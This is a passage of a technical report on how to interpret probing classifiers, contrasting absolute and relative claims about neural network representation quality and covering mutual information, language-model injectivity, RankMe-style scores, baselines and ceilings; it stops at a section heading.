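# Absolute and relative claims about the quality of neural network representations

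## Representations, probes and the two kinds of claim

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, or vector. The vector a layer computes for a given input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. Language networks typically compute one vector for each word, and some compute one for a whole sentence. The network learns to compute these numbers while training on a task such as translation or next-word prediction, and nobody assigns them meanings. A person therefore cannot tell by looking at the vector for "love" in "love is blind" that the word is a noun.

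People who study neural networks want to say that a model represents nouns, tense or sentence structure, and often that it represents them well. To support such claims, they usually train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts some property from the representation. It is harder than it looks to determine which claims a high probe score justifies, largely because it is unclear what representing something "well" means.

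### Training a probe

The property can be anything for which labels exist, such as the part of speech of each word. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) used a method that has since become standard. They trained a network to translate between two languages, froze its parameters, and ran annotated sentences through it to collect one vector per word. They then trained a small separate classifier to predict each word's tag from its vector alone. Because the network was frozen, training the classifier did not change the vectors.

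The simplest probe is linear. Given a vector h, it computes softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights for each possible label, b has one constant per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b. A multilayer perceptron adds one or more hidden layers between the vector and the output, so it can learn patterns that a linear probe can't. Belinkov and colleagues used one hidden layer and found that a linear probe gave similar trends but lower scores.

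*Accuracy* is the share of held-out inputs (inputs not used to train the probe) that the probe labels correctly. *Cross-entropy* also takes the probe's confidence into account. It is the average, over the inputs, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label contributes 0.15 bits to this average, a probability of 0.5 contributes 1 bit, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 6.6 bits. Lower cross-entropy is better, and researchers usually train probes by minimising it.

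Two ideas from information theory connect these scores to the representation. The *entropy* of a property, H(T), is the average uncertainty about its label, in bits, before seeing the representation. The *mutual information*, I(T;R), is the average reduction in that uncertainty from knowing the representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of the savannah that may or may not contain a lion. Whether it contains a lion is at most one bit of information, however many pixels the photograph has.

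Suppose that half the sentences in a collection are in the past tense and half in the present, so the entropy of tense is 1 bit, and that the representation takes only two values. Of the sentences with one value, 90% are past, and of those with the other, 90% are present. The remaining uncertainty about tense is then 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A probe that assigns probability 0.9 to the likelier tense has 90% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits. A second probe that makes the same predictions but assigns them a probability of only 0.7 also has 90% accuracy, but its cross-entropy is 0.64 bits. Estimating the information by subtracting cross-entropy from entropy would therefore give 0.53 bits with the first probe and 0.36 with the second, for the same representation.

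Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that the error always runs in this direction: entropy minus cross-entropy can fall short of the mutual information but cannot exceed it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearrange the terms into an identity:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p ‖ q)

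The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the probe's own error. It measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p, and is 0.17 bits for the timid probe above. With a real network, the experimenter observes the cross-entropy and can estimate the entropy from label counts, but cannot compute the other two terms because the true probabilities are unknown. So a low loss can come from a representation that contains a lot of information about the property, from a probe that fits the task closely, or from both.

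### Where probing came from

Belinkov's critical survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to two papers from 2015. Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation network, and Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image recognition, comparing their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, their probes misclassified 99% of images when reading the input and 31% after the last block of layers, and the error fell almost continuously in between.

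Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small networks on bracketed sums such as "ten minus (five plus three)". To choose between hypotheses about how the networks found the answer, they checked which intermediate results a classifier could recover from the hidden state. The results fitted a strategy of keeping one running total better than one of solving each bracket separately. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, published a standard set of ten probing tasks for sentence vectors, from sentence length to the tense of the main verb.

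Belinkov says that a main motive for all this work is the opacity of learned representations, and the papers support this. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) calls sentence representations "opaque", and Conneau and colleagues complain of "a poor understanding" of what such vectors capture. A model is opaque to a person, in this sense, to the extent that they don't know the parts of its working that matter for their purpose. A probe reduces this opacity only to the extent that the person can draw a sound conclusion from its score.

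### What people took a high score to mean

On that point the early papers were loose. Belinkov finds that researchers read good probing performance in three ways. Some took it as a sign of the *quality* of the representation; Belinkov and colleagues, in the translation study, treat the quality of the classifier as "a proxy" for it. Others spoke of *readability*. Conneau and colleagues write that if a classifier for tense succeeds, the network "is storing readable tense information" in its vectors. A third group, Ettinger and colleagues among them, spoke of *extractability*, which one can pin down as how little data, or how simple a probe, it takes to predict the property. Belinkov's complaint is that such words often appeared without definitions, so that a reader could not tell which of them a given accuracy was supposed to support. (Whether the network itself uses the property is yet another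 matter, and a probe score alone does not settle it.)

In the tense example, Conneau and colleagues report that a probe on a network trained to translate English into French predicts tense with 89.5% accuracy. A probe on the plain average of the word vectors, with no sentence network, reaches 89.1%. Calling tense "readable" is therefore correct, but it leaves out that hardly any of the information seems to need the network.

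A low probe score can suggest that a representation does not encode a property. Adi and colleagues first assume that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, but they immediately weaken this to not encoding it "in a useful way". The weaker version is the defensible one, since another probe, or a probe of another layer, might have succeeded where the first one failed.

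Belinkov asks whether a probe score of, say, 87.8 is high or low, and what it should be compared to. The answer depends on the task, as two examples from Conneau and colleagues show. A score of 87.8 is slightly disappointing for predicting tense, because averaged word vectors do better. The same score is suspiciously good for predicting the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree. Conneau and colleagues estimate that only 84% of the labels for that task are correct, so the probe may well be reproducing the mistakes of the program that made the labels.

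### Absolute and relative claims

An *absolute claim* is a statement that a representation is good, or encodes a property well, with no named comparator. A *relative claim* is a statement that a representation scores better or worse than a named comparator on a named measure.

Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the network, the data that trained the network, and the data for the probing task. A clean comparison changes one of these and keeps the others fixed. The probe has to stay fixed because, as *DirectProbe* (2021) argues, the choice of classifier influences the estimate of a representation's quality. Keeping the training data fixed is harder, because two published networks have usually learned from different data. A ranking of two such networks applies only to the networks as trained, not to their designs.

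Many sentences that sound absolute have a comparison nearby. Adi and colleagues call one type of sentence vector "very good" at capturing sentence length, based on accuracies between 82% and 87%. The same paper reports that always guessing the most common length gives 20.1%, and that averaged word vectors give 45% to 65%. In a footnote, Belinkov and colleagues conclude that translation networks learn "quite good" representations. They base this on their probes' accuracy on Arabic morphology, which reaches up to 81.7%, compared with 84.1% for a dedicated tagger. Both verdicts are relative claims, but the sentences leave out the comparison, so readers miss it when the sentences are quoted alone.

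Belinkov concludes that absolute claims "about representation *quality* seem difficult to make", whereas better controls and metrics now allow relative claims and answers to questions such as how extractable a property is. He does not define the two kinds of claim, and his example is a little awkward, since "how extractable" sounds like an absolute question. But several of the controls he has in mind are differences between two scores, so the answer already includes a comparison. Later writers have stated his position more strongly. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the consensus in Belinkov's survey is that probe accuracy means something "only relative to a declared control", though his conclusion contains no word as strong as "only".

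Two years before the survey, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, drew the distinction differently, between "relative claims between models or components" and "absolute claims about models above baselines". On their usage, the claim that a network beats an untrained copy of itself at predicting parts of speech is absolute. This is partly reasonable, because the claim is about a single model and the untrained copy matters only as a baseline. But the claim still depends on the comparison. In a companion post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt includes a similar comparison in the testable hypothesis behind probing, and without it there would be little to test. The hypothesis is that the representation has features that predict the property, that a specific family of functions can reach after a specific kind of training, that generalise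 to unseen examples, and that do all this "better than a baseline representation".

This report counts both of Hewitt and Liang's kinds of claim as relative, because both involve an explicit comparison. This also resolves an apparent contradiction, since the "absolute" claims that Hewitt and Liang allow are not the ones that Belinkov doubts.

### One score, four claims

Two of Conneau and colleagues' tasks show how much the form of a claim matters. In the tree-depth task, the probe predicts the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree from eight possible answers. In the other, it detects whether someone has replaced one word of the sentence with another. The two network rows below are for the same recurrent network design, before and after training.

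| Source of the prediction | Tree depth (%) | Intruder word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 17.9 | 50.0 |
| Probe on averaged word vectors | 37.1 | 54.2 |
| Probe on the untrained network | 46.2 | 73.3 |
| Probe on the network trained to translate English into French | 51.7 | 73.2 |
| Estimated ceiling | 84.0 | 81.2 |

Without a comparator, the claim would be that the translation network represents tree depth well, and the evidence would be the figure 51.7. Readers might see a bare pass if they think of a school exam, or be more impressed if they know that there are eight possible answers, but either way they would not learn much about the network.

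It is better to compare the network with a baseline than to report its score alone. The network scores 33.8 points higher than always guessing the most common label, but this is a rather weak claim because averaged word vectors also beat that baseline, by 19.2 points. The network beats its untrained version by only 5.5 points.

One can also rank two representations. A network of the same design, trained instead to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scores 41.6 on tree depth, which is ten points below the translation network and also below the untrained network. The ranking of the two trained networks would hold even if both representations were poor.

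The remaining form gives a score's position between a floor and a ceiling, calculated as the score minus the floor, divided by the ceiling minus the floor. It is the easiest form to mistake for an absolute claim because it looks the most like a grade. On tree depth, the translation network is 51% of the way to the ceiling when the floor is the most common label, but only 15% when the floor is the untrained network. On the intruder task, the same change of floor moves the result from 74% to slightly below zero, because the untrained network does as well as the trained one.

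## Why a claim of absolute quality is hard to support

On the intruder task, changing the floor turned a good result into a poor one. A measure of quality that needed no floor would avoid this problem, but each of the candidates involves some other choice. A probe's score depends on the probe and the data as well as on the representation. Mutual information needs no probe, but in many networks it is the same at every layer, whether or not the network has been trained. Limiting which probes are allowed restores the differences, but researchers disagree about which limit is right. A representation can also be good for one purpose and bad for another, so a claim about its quality has to specify the purpose.

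### Probes and thermometers

A score can depend on the probe and still measure an absolute quality, just as a temperature reading depends on the thermometer although the room has a temperature. But two working thermometers agree closely, and if they don't, there is a way to find out which one is inaccurate. A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer can both work perfectly and still give different scores for the same representation, and neither score is more correct unless both approximate some further quantity.

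Belinkov notes that in a few studies, more complex probes raised the scores but left the ranking of the representations much the same, though he calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal. This gives some support to relative claims, but the level of any single score still depends on the probe. He adds that the ranking can reverse under other measures, such as selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a task that a probe can only memorise).

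Even with a perfect probe, the result depends on the data. If a dataset is split evenly between past and present sentences, a network's representation can hold up to 1 bit of information about tense. If 95% of the sentences are in the past tense, the same network's representation can hold at most 0.29 bits, and always guessing "past" is right 95% of the time.

### The data-processing inequality

Probes might be approximating the mutual information between labels and vectors, which depends only on how the two occur together and is defined without reference to any probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should aim to estimate this quantity, but they also prove a theorem that makes the aim much less attractive.

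The theorem uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. For any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

Computing f(X) from X cannot add information about T, because anyone who has X can compute f(X) themselves. A network computes its representation R from the sentence S alone, so R cannot hold more information about the property T than S does (I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S)).

Now suppose that the network never gives two different sentences the same representation. Then some function leads from each representation back to its sentence. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R), and the two results together give

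I(T;R) = I(T;S)

The representation holds exactly as much information about the property as the sentence, and this is true for every property.

Pimentel and colleagues state the theorem for BERT, a language network from Google that reads a whole sentence at once. They assume that BERT never computes the same vector for two different sentences or for two positions in a sentence. They argue that a coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, since BERT does not draw its vectors at random. They also set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

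If BERT gives different sentences different representations, a perfect probe on it measures how much a sentence reveals about the parts of speech of its words. This amount is a property of English, so it would be the same for any other network that meets the condition.

Mutual information still distinguishes some representations. The average of a sentence's word vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so it has lost the word order. The equality applies only to networks that give different inputs different representations, and it was an open question whether real networks do.

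### Whether language models keep their inputs apart

A function is *injective* if it never sends two inputs to the same output. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, these models give any two different prompts different vectors at their last token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers had often assumed that language models weren't injective, and many of the operations inside them are not.

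The proof starts from two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the network's parameters. The network's components are all real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so this distance is either zero for every setting of the parameters or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw almost surely misses. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a setting that separates the two prompts. They then show that a step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot move a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training almost surely never makes the two vectors identical.

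The theorem's conditions are fairly mild: a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. But the theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. Uniqueness is therefore still an assumption for BERT, though the theorem makes it more believable.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions by running 100,000 prompts through several models. They made about 5 billion pairwise comparisons and found no two identical last-token vectors in any layer. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.62, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For two smaller models, they took the ten closest prompts, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs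 per model, again finding no collisions. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each exactly from the hidden vectors of GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens at each position until the vector matched.

The recovery method needs the vectors at every position of a layer. Recovering a prompt from its last vector alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to future work. Injectivity guarantees that different prompts get different vectors, but not that the vectors are far apart. In the first layer of Llama, the smallest distance was 0.001. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

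The theorem holds at random initialisation as well as after training, so a decoder-only model with random weights has exactly as much information about every property of its prompt as the trained model. Mutual information therefore cannot support even the modest claim that training improved the representation.

The amount of information about the label also cannot explain the best-known probing results. Alain and Bengio's probes of ResNet-50 made fewer errors at deeper layers, even though this information cannot increase from one layer to the next, so something else must have improved. Neuroscientists call the corresponding mistake "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) note in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects.

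Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". This is right for the last token but doesn't extend to earlier ones. The vector for "love" at the start of "love is blind" cannot depend on the two words that follow, so if a probe on that vector fails to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb, it is because the information is missing.

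### The encrypted message

Suppose the last layer of a network encrypts each sentence with a fixed secret key. Different sentences give different ciphertexts, so the derivation above applies unchanged. The ciphertext holds exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original sentence, yet almost everyone would call it a terrible representation of parts of speech.

One can consistently hold that the ciphertext is as good as the plaintext and that any difficulty in reading it is due to the reader. But then every injective representation is equally good, so calling one good doesn't distinguish it from the others. If quality also includes how hard the information is to extract, it depends on the reader. The ciphertext is easy to read with the key and practically impossible to read without it, and nothing in the ciphertext itself determines which reader should count.

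(The fixed key is essential. With a fresh random key for every sentence, the ciphertext would no longer be a function of the sentence alone, and the theorem would not apply.)

Pimentel and Cotterell, who helped prove the theorem, changed the framework a year later in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They point out that mutual information describes what someone could extract if they knew the true probabilities, which nobody does. They replace it with the information available to an agent who starts with certain beliefs and updates them on a limited number of labelled examples. This information is the agent's cross-entropy without the representation minus its cross-entropy with it.

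The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this quantity, so processing can increase it, as when someone decrypts a message. The quantity can also be negative, for example when an agent wrongly expects two unrelated variables to match and so predicts one worse after seeing the other. But if the agent has unlimited data and beliefs flexible enough to include the truth, the quantity converges to ordinary mutual information, and the differences between injective representations disappear again. Those differences come from the agent's limits, which the experimenter sets.

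### Strong probes and simple probes

Pimentel and colleagues say experimenters should choose the strongest probe available. Since entropy minus cross-entropy never exceeds the mutual information, the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with varying numbers of layers and hidden units and kept the best. Hewitt and Liang had worried that a strong probe might learn the task by itself instead of finding structure in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues reject this worry, saying there is "no difference" between the two in information-theoretic terms.

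For someone who wants to estimate mutual information, this is correct, and a weak probe just gives a worse estimate. But estimating it is a weak aim, because their own theorem already establishes the true value. Their results also show that the strongest available probe can be far from perfect. For Basque parts of speech, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while the best probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, left only 0.29. With perfect probes, BERT could not do worse than fastText, because they assume that BERT's vectors also identify the word. They attribute BERT's worse result to limited training data.

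They concede that simple probes may instead reveal whether the information is in a form that later processing can easily use. In their view, nobody had yet properly defined what makes information easy to use. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

The usual argument for linear probes is that if one can find a property in the vector, the next layer could find it too, because units in that layer also start by taking weighted sums of the vector's numbers. A powerful probe might instead assemble the property from pieces that the network never combines. Belinkov recounts that Hupkes and colleagues raised this risk early on.

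Neuroscientists made the same argument about brain regions, and many used only linear decoders for that reason. Ivanova and colleagues report doubts about this argument in both fields. Many computations in the branches of a nerve cell are nonlinear, so a brain region may use information that a linear decoder misses. Most transformations between layers of a language network are also nonlinear. A linear probe is therefore a conservative test of what later layers could read, and its failure to find information is weak evidence that those layers can't read it.

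Ivanova and colleagues recommend choosing the probe to fit the research goal. If the goal is to learn whether brain scans can predict a disease at all, the probe can have any complexity. If the goal is to find out how a network arranges the information, the form of the probe is the hypothesis, and success with a simple form is more interesting. This seems the most sensible way to settle the dispute, since the two sides mostly have different goals. But it means the same representation can properly receive different scores depending on the goal.

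Researchers could still agree on a convention, such as always using linear probes. Usable information, meaning the information that a stated family of probes can extract from a representation, would then be well defined for a given dataset. The convention would remove the arbitrary choice of probe, but it would not establish how much usable information counts as a lot.

### Good for what?

Even when researchers agree on a probe, their results can depend on how they label what they are looking for. In a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, researchers labelled each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and nonlinear ones did well. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later changed the labels to "current player's piece", "opponent's piece" and "empty", and linear probes worked. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can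 translate one set of labels into the other. The network's representation of the board had looked hard to read because nobody had yet tried the labels that made it easy to read.

A probing study can score only the properties that someone chose to label, and those properties matter for some purposes and not for others. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, and the average gain ranged from 2% to 16%. But the model predicts the next word from its final layer, so which layer has the best representation depends on whether it is used for tasks like these or for continuing a text.

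Averaging over many tasks still depends on a choice of purpose, because someone has to decide which tasks to include and how to weight them. The purpose would stop mattering only if one representation beat another on every property for every reader, and even that would be a relative claim, though an unusually strong one.

### Scores that need no labels

The main attempt to avoid these problems is to score the geometry of the vectors themselves, without a probe or a property. The best-known score of this kind is *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which was designed for image networks that learn from unlabelled pictures by giving similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture. Such networks can collapse, meaning that the vectors for all pictures end up in a small number of directions.

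To compute the score, one puts the vectors for many inputs into a matrix Z, one row per input, and finds its singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on. These measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

RankMe(Z) = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ + ε

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a tiny constant that prevents numerical trouble. The sum is an entropy, so the score is a smooth count of the directions in use, or *effective rank*. With four equal singular values it is 4, and with one non-zero value it is 1. If one direction has 70% of the total and three others have 10% each, it is about 2.6.

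A linear probe cannot increase the rank of the vectors it receives, so vectors that span too few directions limit how many classes it can tell apart. This gives reason to expect that a low rank hurts, but much less reason to expect that a high rank helps. For example, replacing every vector with random noise would push RankMe close to its maximum while destroying all the information.

Garrido and colleagues validated RankMe against the accuracy of linear probes, using 110 networks, five training methods and 11 image datasets. Within a method, networks with higher RankMe generally had higher accuracy. Choosing training settings by the highest RankMe, rather than with the help of labels, lowered accuracy by less than half a point on average. That is impressive for a score that takes minutes to compute, and the benefit is largest where labels are scarce. Garrido and colleagues call a high rank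 necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method. For one method, the network with the highest rank was not the best on a dataset of car photographs.

*Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) reports significant positive correlations between a version of RankMe and performance on four speech tasks.

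Skean and colleagues propose a wider set of measures for language models. Their *entropy* resembles the logarithm of RankMe but uses the squares of the singular values, so the directions with the largest singular values count for more. Their *curvature* treats the vectors of successive tokens as points on a path and takes the average angle by which the path turns. They compared these and other measures with scores on the 32 text tasks for Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and found strong relationships throughout.

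Their main statistic for this was distance correlation, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for strong dependence. Because it is never negative, a high value shows that entropy and performance are related, but not whether more entropy is better. Other results in the same paper point in both directions, so a layer's entropy alone does not show whether its representation is good. Pythia often does best around the middle layers, where its entropy dips, which suggests that lower is better. But a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning has higher entropy than the original, which Skean and colleagues interpret as a richer representation. Two versions of Llama 3 adapted by other researchers for text-embedding tasks also differed, with one having higher entropy than the original and the other lower.

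### Where the scores fail

The broadest negative result comes from Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small language models with different sizes, amounts of data and training settings. They measured the effective rank of the matrix that turns the last vector into scores for each word, which is a set of weights and not a representation. The best models often had a high effective rank, but many poor ones did too. Some of the smallest models had nearly the same loss but differed in effective rank by a factor of eight. Larger training batches raised the rank without reliably improving performance. The geometry of last-layer representations hardly changed across training settings and did not account for the differences in performance. None of the measures they tried reliably predicted performance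 on later tasks.

In a smaller experiment, the score moved in the wrong direction. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, damaged a language model with 0.6 billion parameters by training it repeatedly on the same eight examples. Its loss on held-out text ended up 75% higher than in a healthy run. RankMe, computed after subtracting the average vector, rose from 813 to 878, and a related measure of effective rank nearly doubled, although higher values are usually taken to mean better representations. When Wang instead damaged the model with an excessive learning rate, this version of RankMe fell, as expected, while the original version, without the subtraction, was inconsistent across repetitions. The experiment covers one model with three repetitions of each run, and Wang measured loss rather than performance on tasks. It shows that the score can rise or fall when a model is damaged,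 but not how often it rises.

A score can also predict one kind of performance but not another. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) studies networks that match images with captions. Enlarging the part that processes text raised both RankMe and the accuracy of linear probes, as Garrido and colleagues would expect, but it can make the networks worse at classifying images without further training. In the single pair of models tested in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), the small model's effective rank weakly predicted how much probability the larger model would add to the right answer, but did not predict whether the larger model would change the answer.

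### Whether label-free scores are relative after all

RankMe measures how widely a set of vectors spreads, so a score of 813 can be stated without a comparator. Treating that spread as evidence of quality relies on its observed correlation with probe accuracy, which depends on the choice of probes, properties and datasets. The correlation has also been checked only for certain kinds of network and training, and Wang's repeated examples fell outside them. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only across models with matching training settings, and alongside tests on actual tasks. Garrido and colleagues had said much the same about runs of a single method. As evidence of quality, the scores therefore support only fairly narrow relative claims.

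The one exception is a network that gives every input the same vector. Its representation contains no information, so one can call it bad without naming a comparator, a probe or a purpose. But the vectors have to be exactly identical, and a score close to the minimum, seen alone, can make a healthy model look collapsed. In the middle layer of an undamaged copy of the model, Wang found that a single direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance. The covariance-based effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, while RankMe on the same vectors was 120. After Wang rescaled all the vectors to the same length, the covariance-based effective rank rose to 309.

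## Baselines, ceilings and information beyond a baseline

An experimenter can compare a representation's score with several floors or with a ceiling. A floor is a simpler source of predictions that a good representation should beat, and a ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score. Beating each floor rules out a different explanation for a high score, and a network can beat one floor easily and another only narrowly.

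### What each floor rules out

Baselines for a single task can be far apart, as they are for the tense task of Conneau and colleagues. A network trained to translate English into French scores 89.5% on this task.

| Floor | Accuracy on tense (%) | Network's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 50.0 | 39.5 |
| Sentence length alone | 56.5 | 33.0 |
| Which words occur | 77.7 | 11.8 |
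| Average of static word vectors | 89.1 | 0.4 |

The simplest baseline ignores the input and always guesses the most common label. Accuracy above this baseline shows, unless it is due to chance, that the representation and the property are not independent. This is weak evidence of quality, since a classifier given only sentence length can also beat the baseline. Conneau and colleagues kept the baseline low by including roughly equal numbers of sentences for each label, so it is about 50% in a task with two labels and about 5% in a task with twenty.

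The next two rows use surface features, which anyone could read from the text without a network. The word-based classifier does well even though Conneau and colleagues made sure that no main verb form in the test sentences had served as a main verb form in training, so it could not simply memorize the tense of each form. It can instead infer the tense from the other verbs, because the main verb's tense is also the most frequent tense in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences.

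For a property of single words, such as part of speech, the baseline assigns each word its most common tag in the training data. If "record" is most often a noun there, the baseline labels it a noun even in "they record songs". A probe can beat this baseline by using context or by correctly tagging words missing from the training data.

Static word vectors are a stronger baseline because they carry information from a large collection of text. A past-tense verb that the probe has never seen still has a vector similar to those of other past-tense verbs. Beating this baseline is therefore better evidence that the network gets useful information from context. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) tested four networks this way and found strong representations of syntax, but only small improvements over a non-contextual baseline on semantic tasks. The strength of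 the baseline also depends on the property. Averaging the word vectors in a sentence discards word order, so the average is no better than chance at detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, and is easy to beat on that task.

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, so comparing the two shows what training contributed. Researchers don't all randomise the same parts. Conneau and colleagues kept trained word vectors and randomised only the network that takes them as input, so their comparison leaves out what training the word vectors contributed, which a comparison with a fully random network would include.

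### Why untrained networks score well

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) is the fullest early study of this floor. Zhang and Bowman trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on four tasks: predicting neighbouring words (language modelling), translating into German, predicting the next sentence, and reproducing the input (autoencoding). The networks had similar architectures and learned from the same sentences, so differences in training data could not explain the results. For comparison, they added a network whose weights, including its word vectors, were all random.

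Zhang and Bowman's probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, and its supertag, a much finer label from a set of 1,327 that describes how the word combines with its neighbours. The labelled data was about 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Zhang and Bowman also trained probes on 10% and 1% of the sentences.

The table gives accuracy for networks trained on 5 million sentences, using the better of each network's two recurrent layers.

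| Source of the prediction | Part of speech: all data | 10% | 1% | Supertag: all data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Autoencoder | 92.1 | 89.6 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| Language model in both directions | 96.6 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 83.0 |

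With all the data, the untrained network is only 2.9 points behind the language model on part-of-speech tagging, and it is 3.8 points ahead of a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. That baseline ignores context, so the network seems to provide information about context even without training.

It does, in a crude way. An untrained network assigns each word a random vector and mixes it with the vectors of nearby words, using random weights. Random mixing rarely makes two different inputs coincide, so the result still identifies the word and carries traces of its neighbours. With enough labelled text, a probe can learn which tags go with which combinations of words. (Engineers exploit the same effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network random and train only the classifier that reads it.)

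Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing among about a thousand moderately common words. Probes on the untrained network did better than probes on any trained network. With only 1% of the labelled sentences, a probe had too few word combinations to memorise, and the untrained network did worse than a baseline that guesses each word's most common tag. It trailed the language model on part-of-speech tagging by 19.5 points, compared with 2.9 when all the labelled sentences were used.

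They conclude that the trained networks capture real syntactic features. The evidence rules out the explanation that trained networks score higher because they make neighbouring words easier to identify. The probes may still memorise to some extent, an effect Hewitt and Liang later measured with random labels.

The amount of probe data can also reverse a ranking. The untrained network beats the autoencoder on both properties when the probe is trained on all the data, but loses on both when the probe is trained on 1% of it. Whether autoencoder training helped therefore depends on the size of the probe's training set. Language modelling, however, ranks above translation in every column. On parts of speech, a language model trained on only 1 million sentences scored 96.4%, slightly higher than the 96.0% scored by the translation network trained on 5 million.

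### Ceilings

Belinkov lists three ceilings that researchers have used: human performance, the best published result, and a model trained specifically for the property.

Human performance, when used as a ceiling, can refer to several different measurements. Conneau and colleagues used three methods for their ten tasks. For sentence length and word content, they set the ceiling at 100%, because a patient person could always find the answer. For tasks whose labels came from an automatic parser, one of them checked 200 test sentences per task and took the share of correct labels as the ceiling. For tasks with altered sentences, they asked paid online workers whether 1,000 sentences were acceptable and took a majority vote. This gave a ceiling of 98% for swapped words but only 81.2% for intruder words, because some replacements happen to make acceptable sentences.

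The second method doesn't measure human performance or give a strict upper limit. For tense, both the translation network and averaged word vectors exceed the 85.0% ceiling. As with tree depth, the probes may be reproducing the parser's mistakes. Sampling error may also contribute, since an estimate of 85% from 200 sentences has a 95% margin of error of about five points either way.

If the ceiling is the best published result, it rises as the field improves, so a representation can fall further below it without changing. The published system may also have had more labelled data than the probe. A model trained specifically to predict the property allows a closer comparison, because the experimenter can train all its parameters on the same labelled data as the probe. But a probe on a frozen network that has learned from millions of sentences can beat a dedicated model trained on only a few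 thousand labelled ones, in which case the dedicated model's score is another baseline rather than a ceiling.

### Where 87.8 falls

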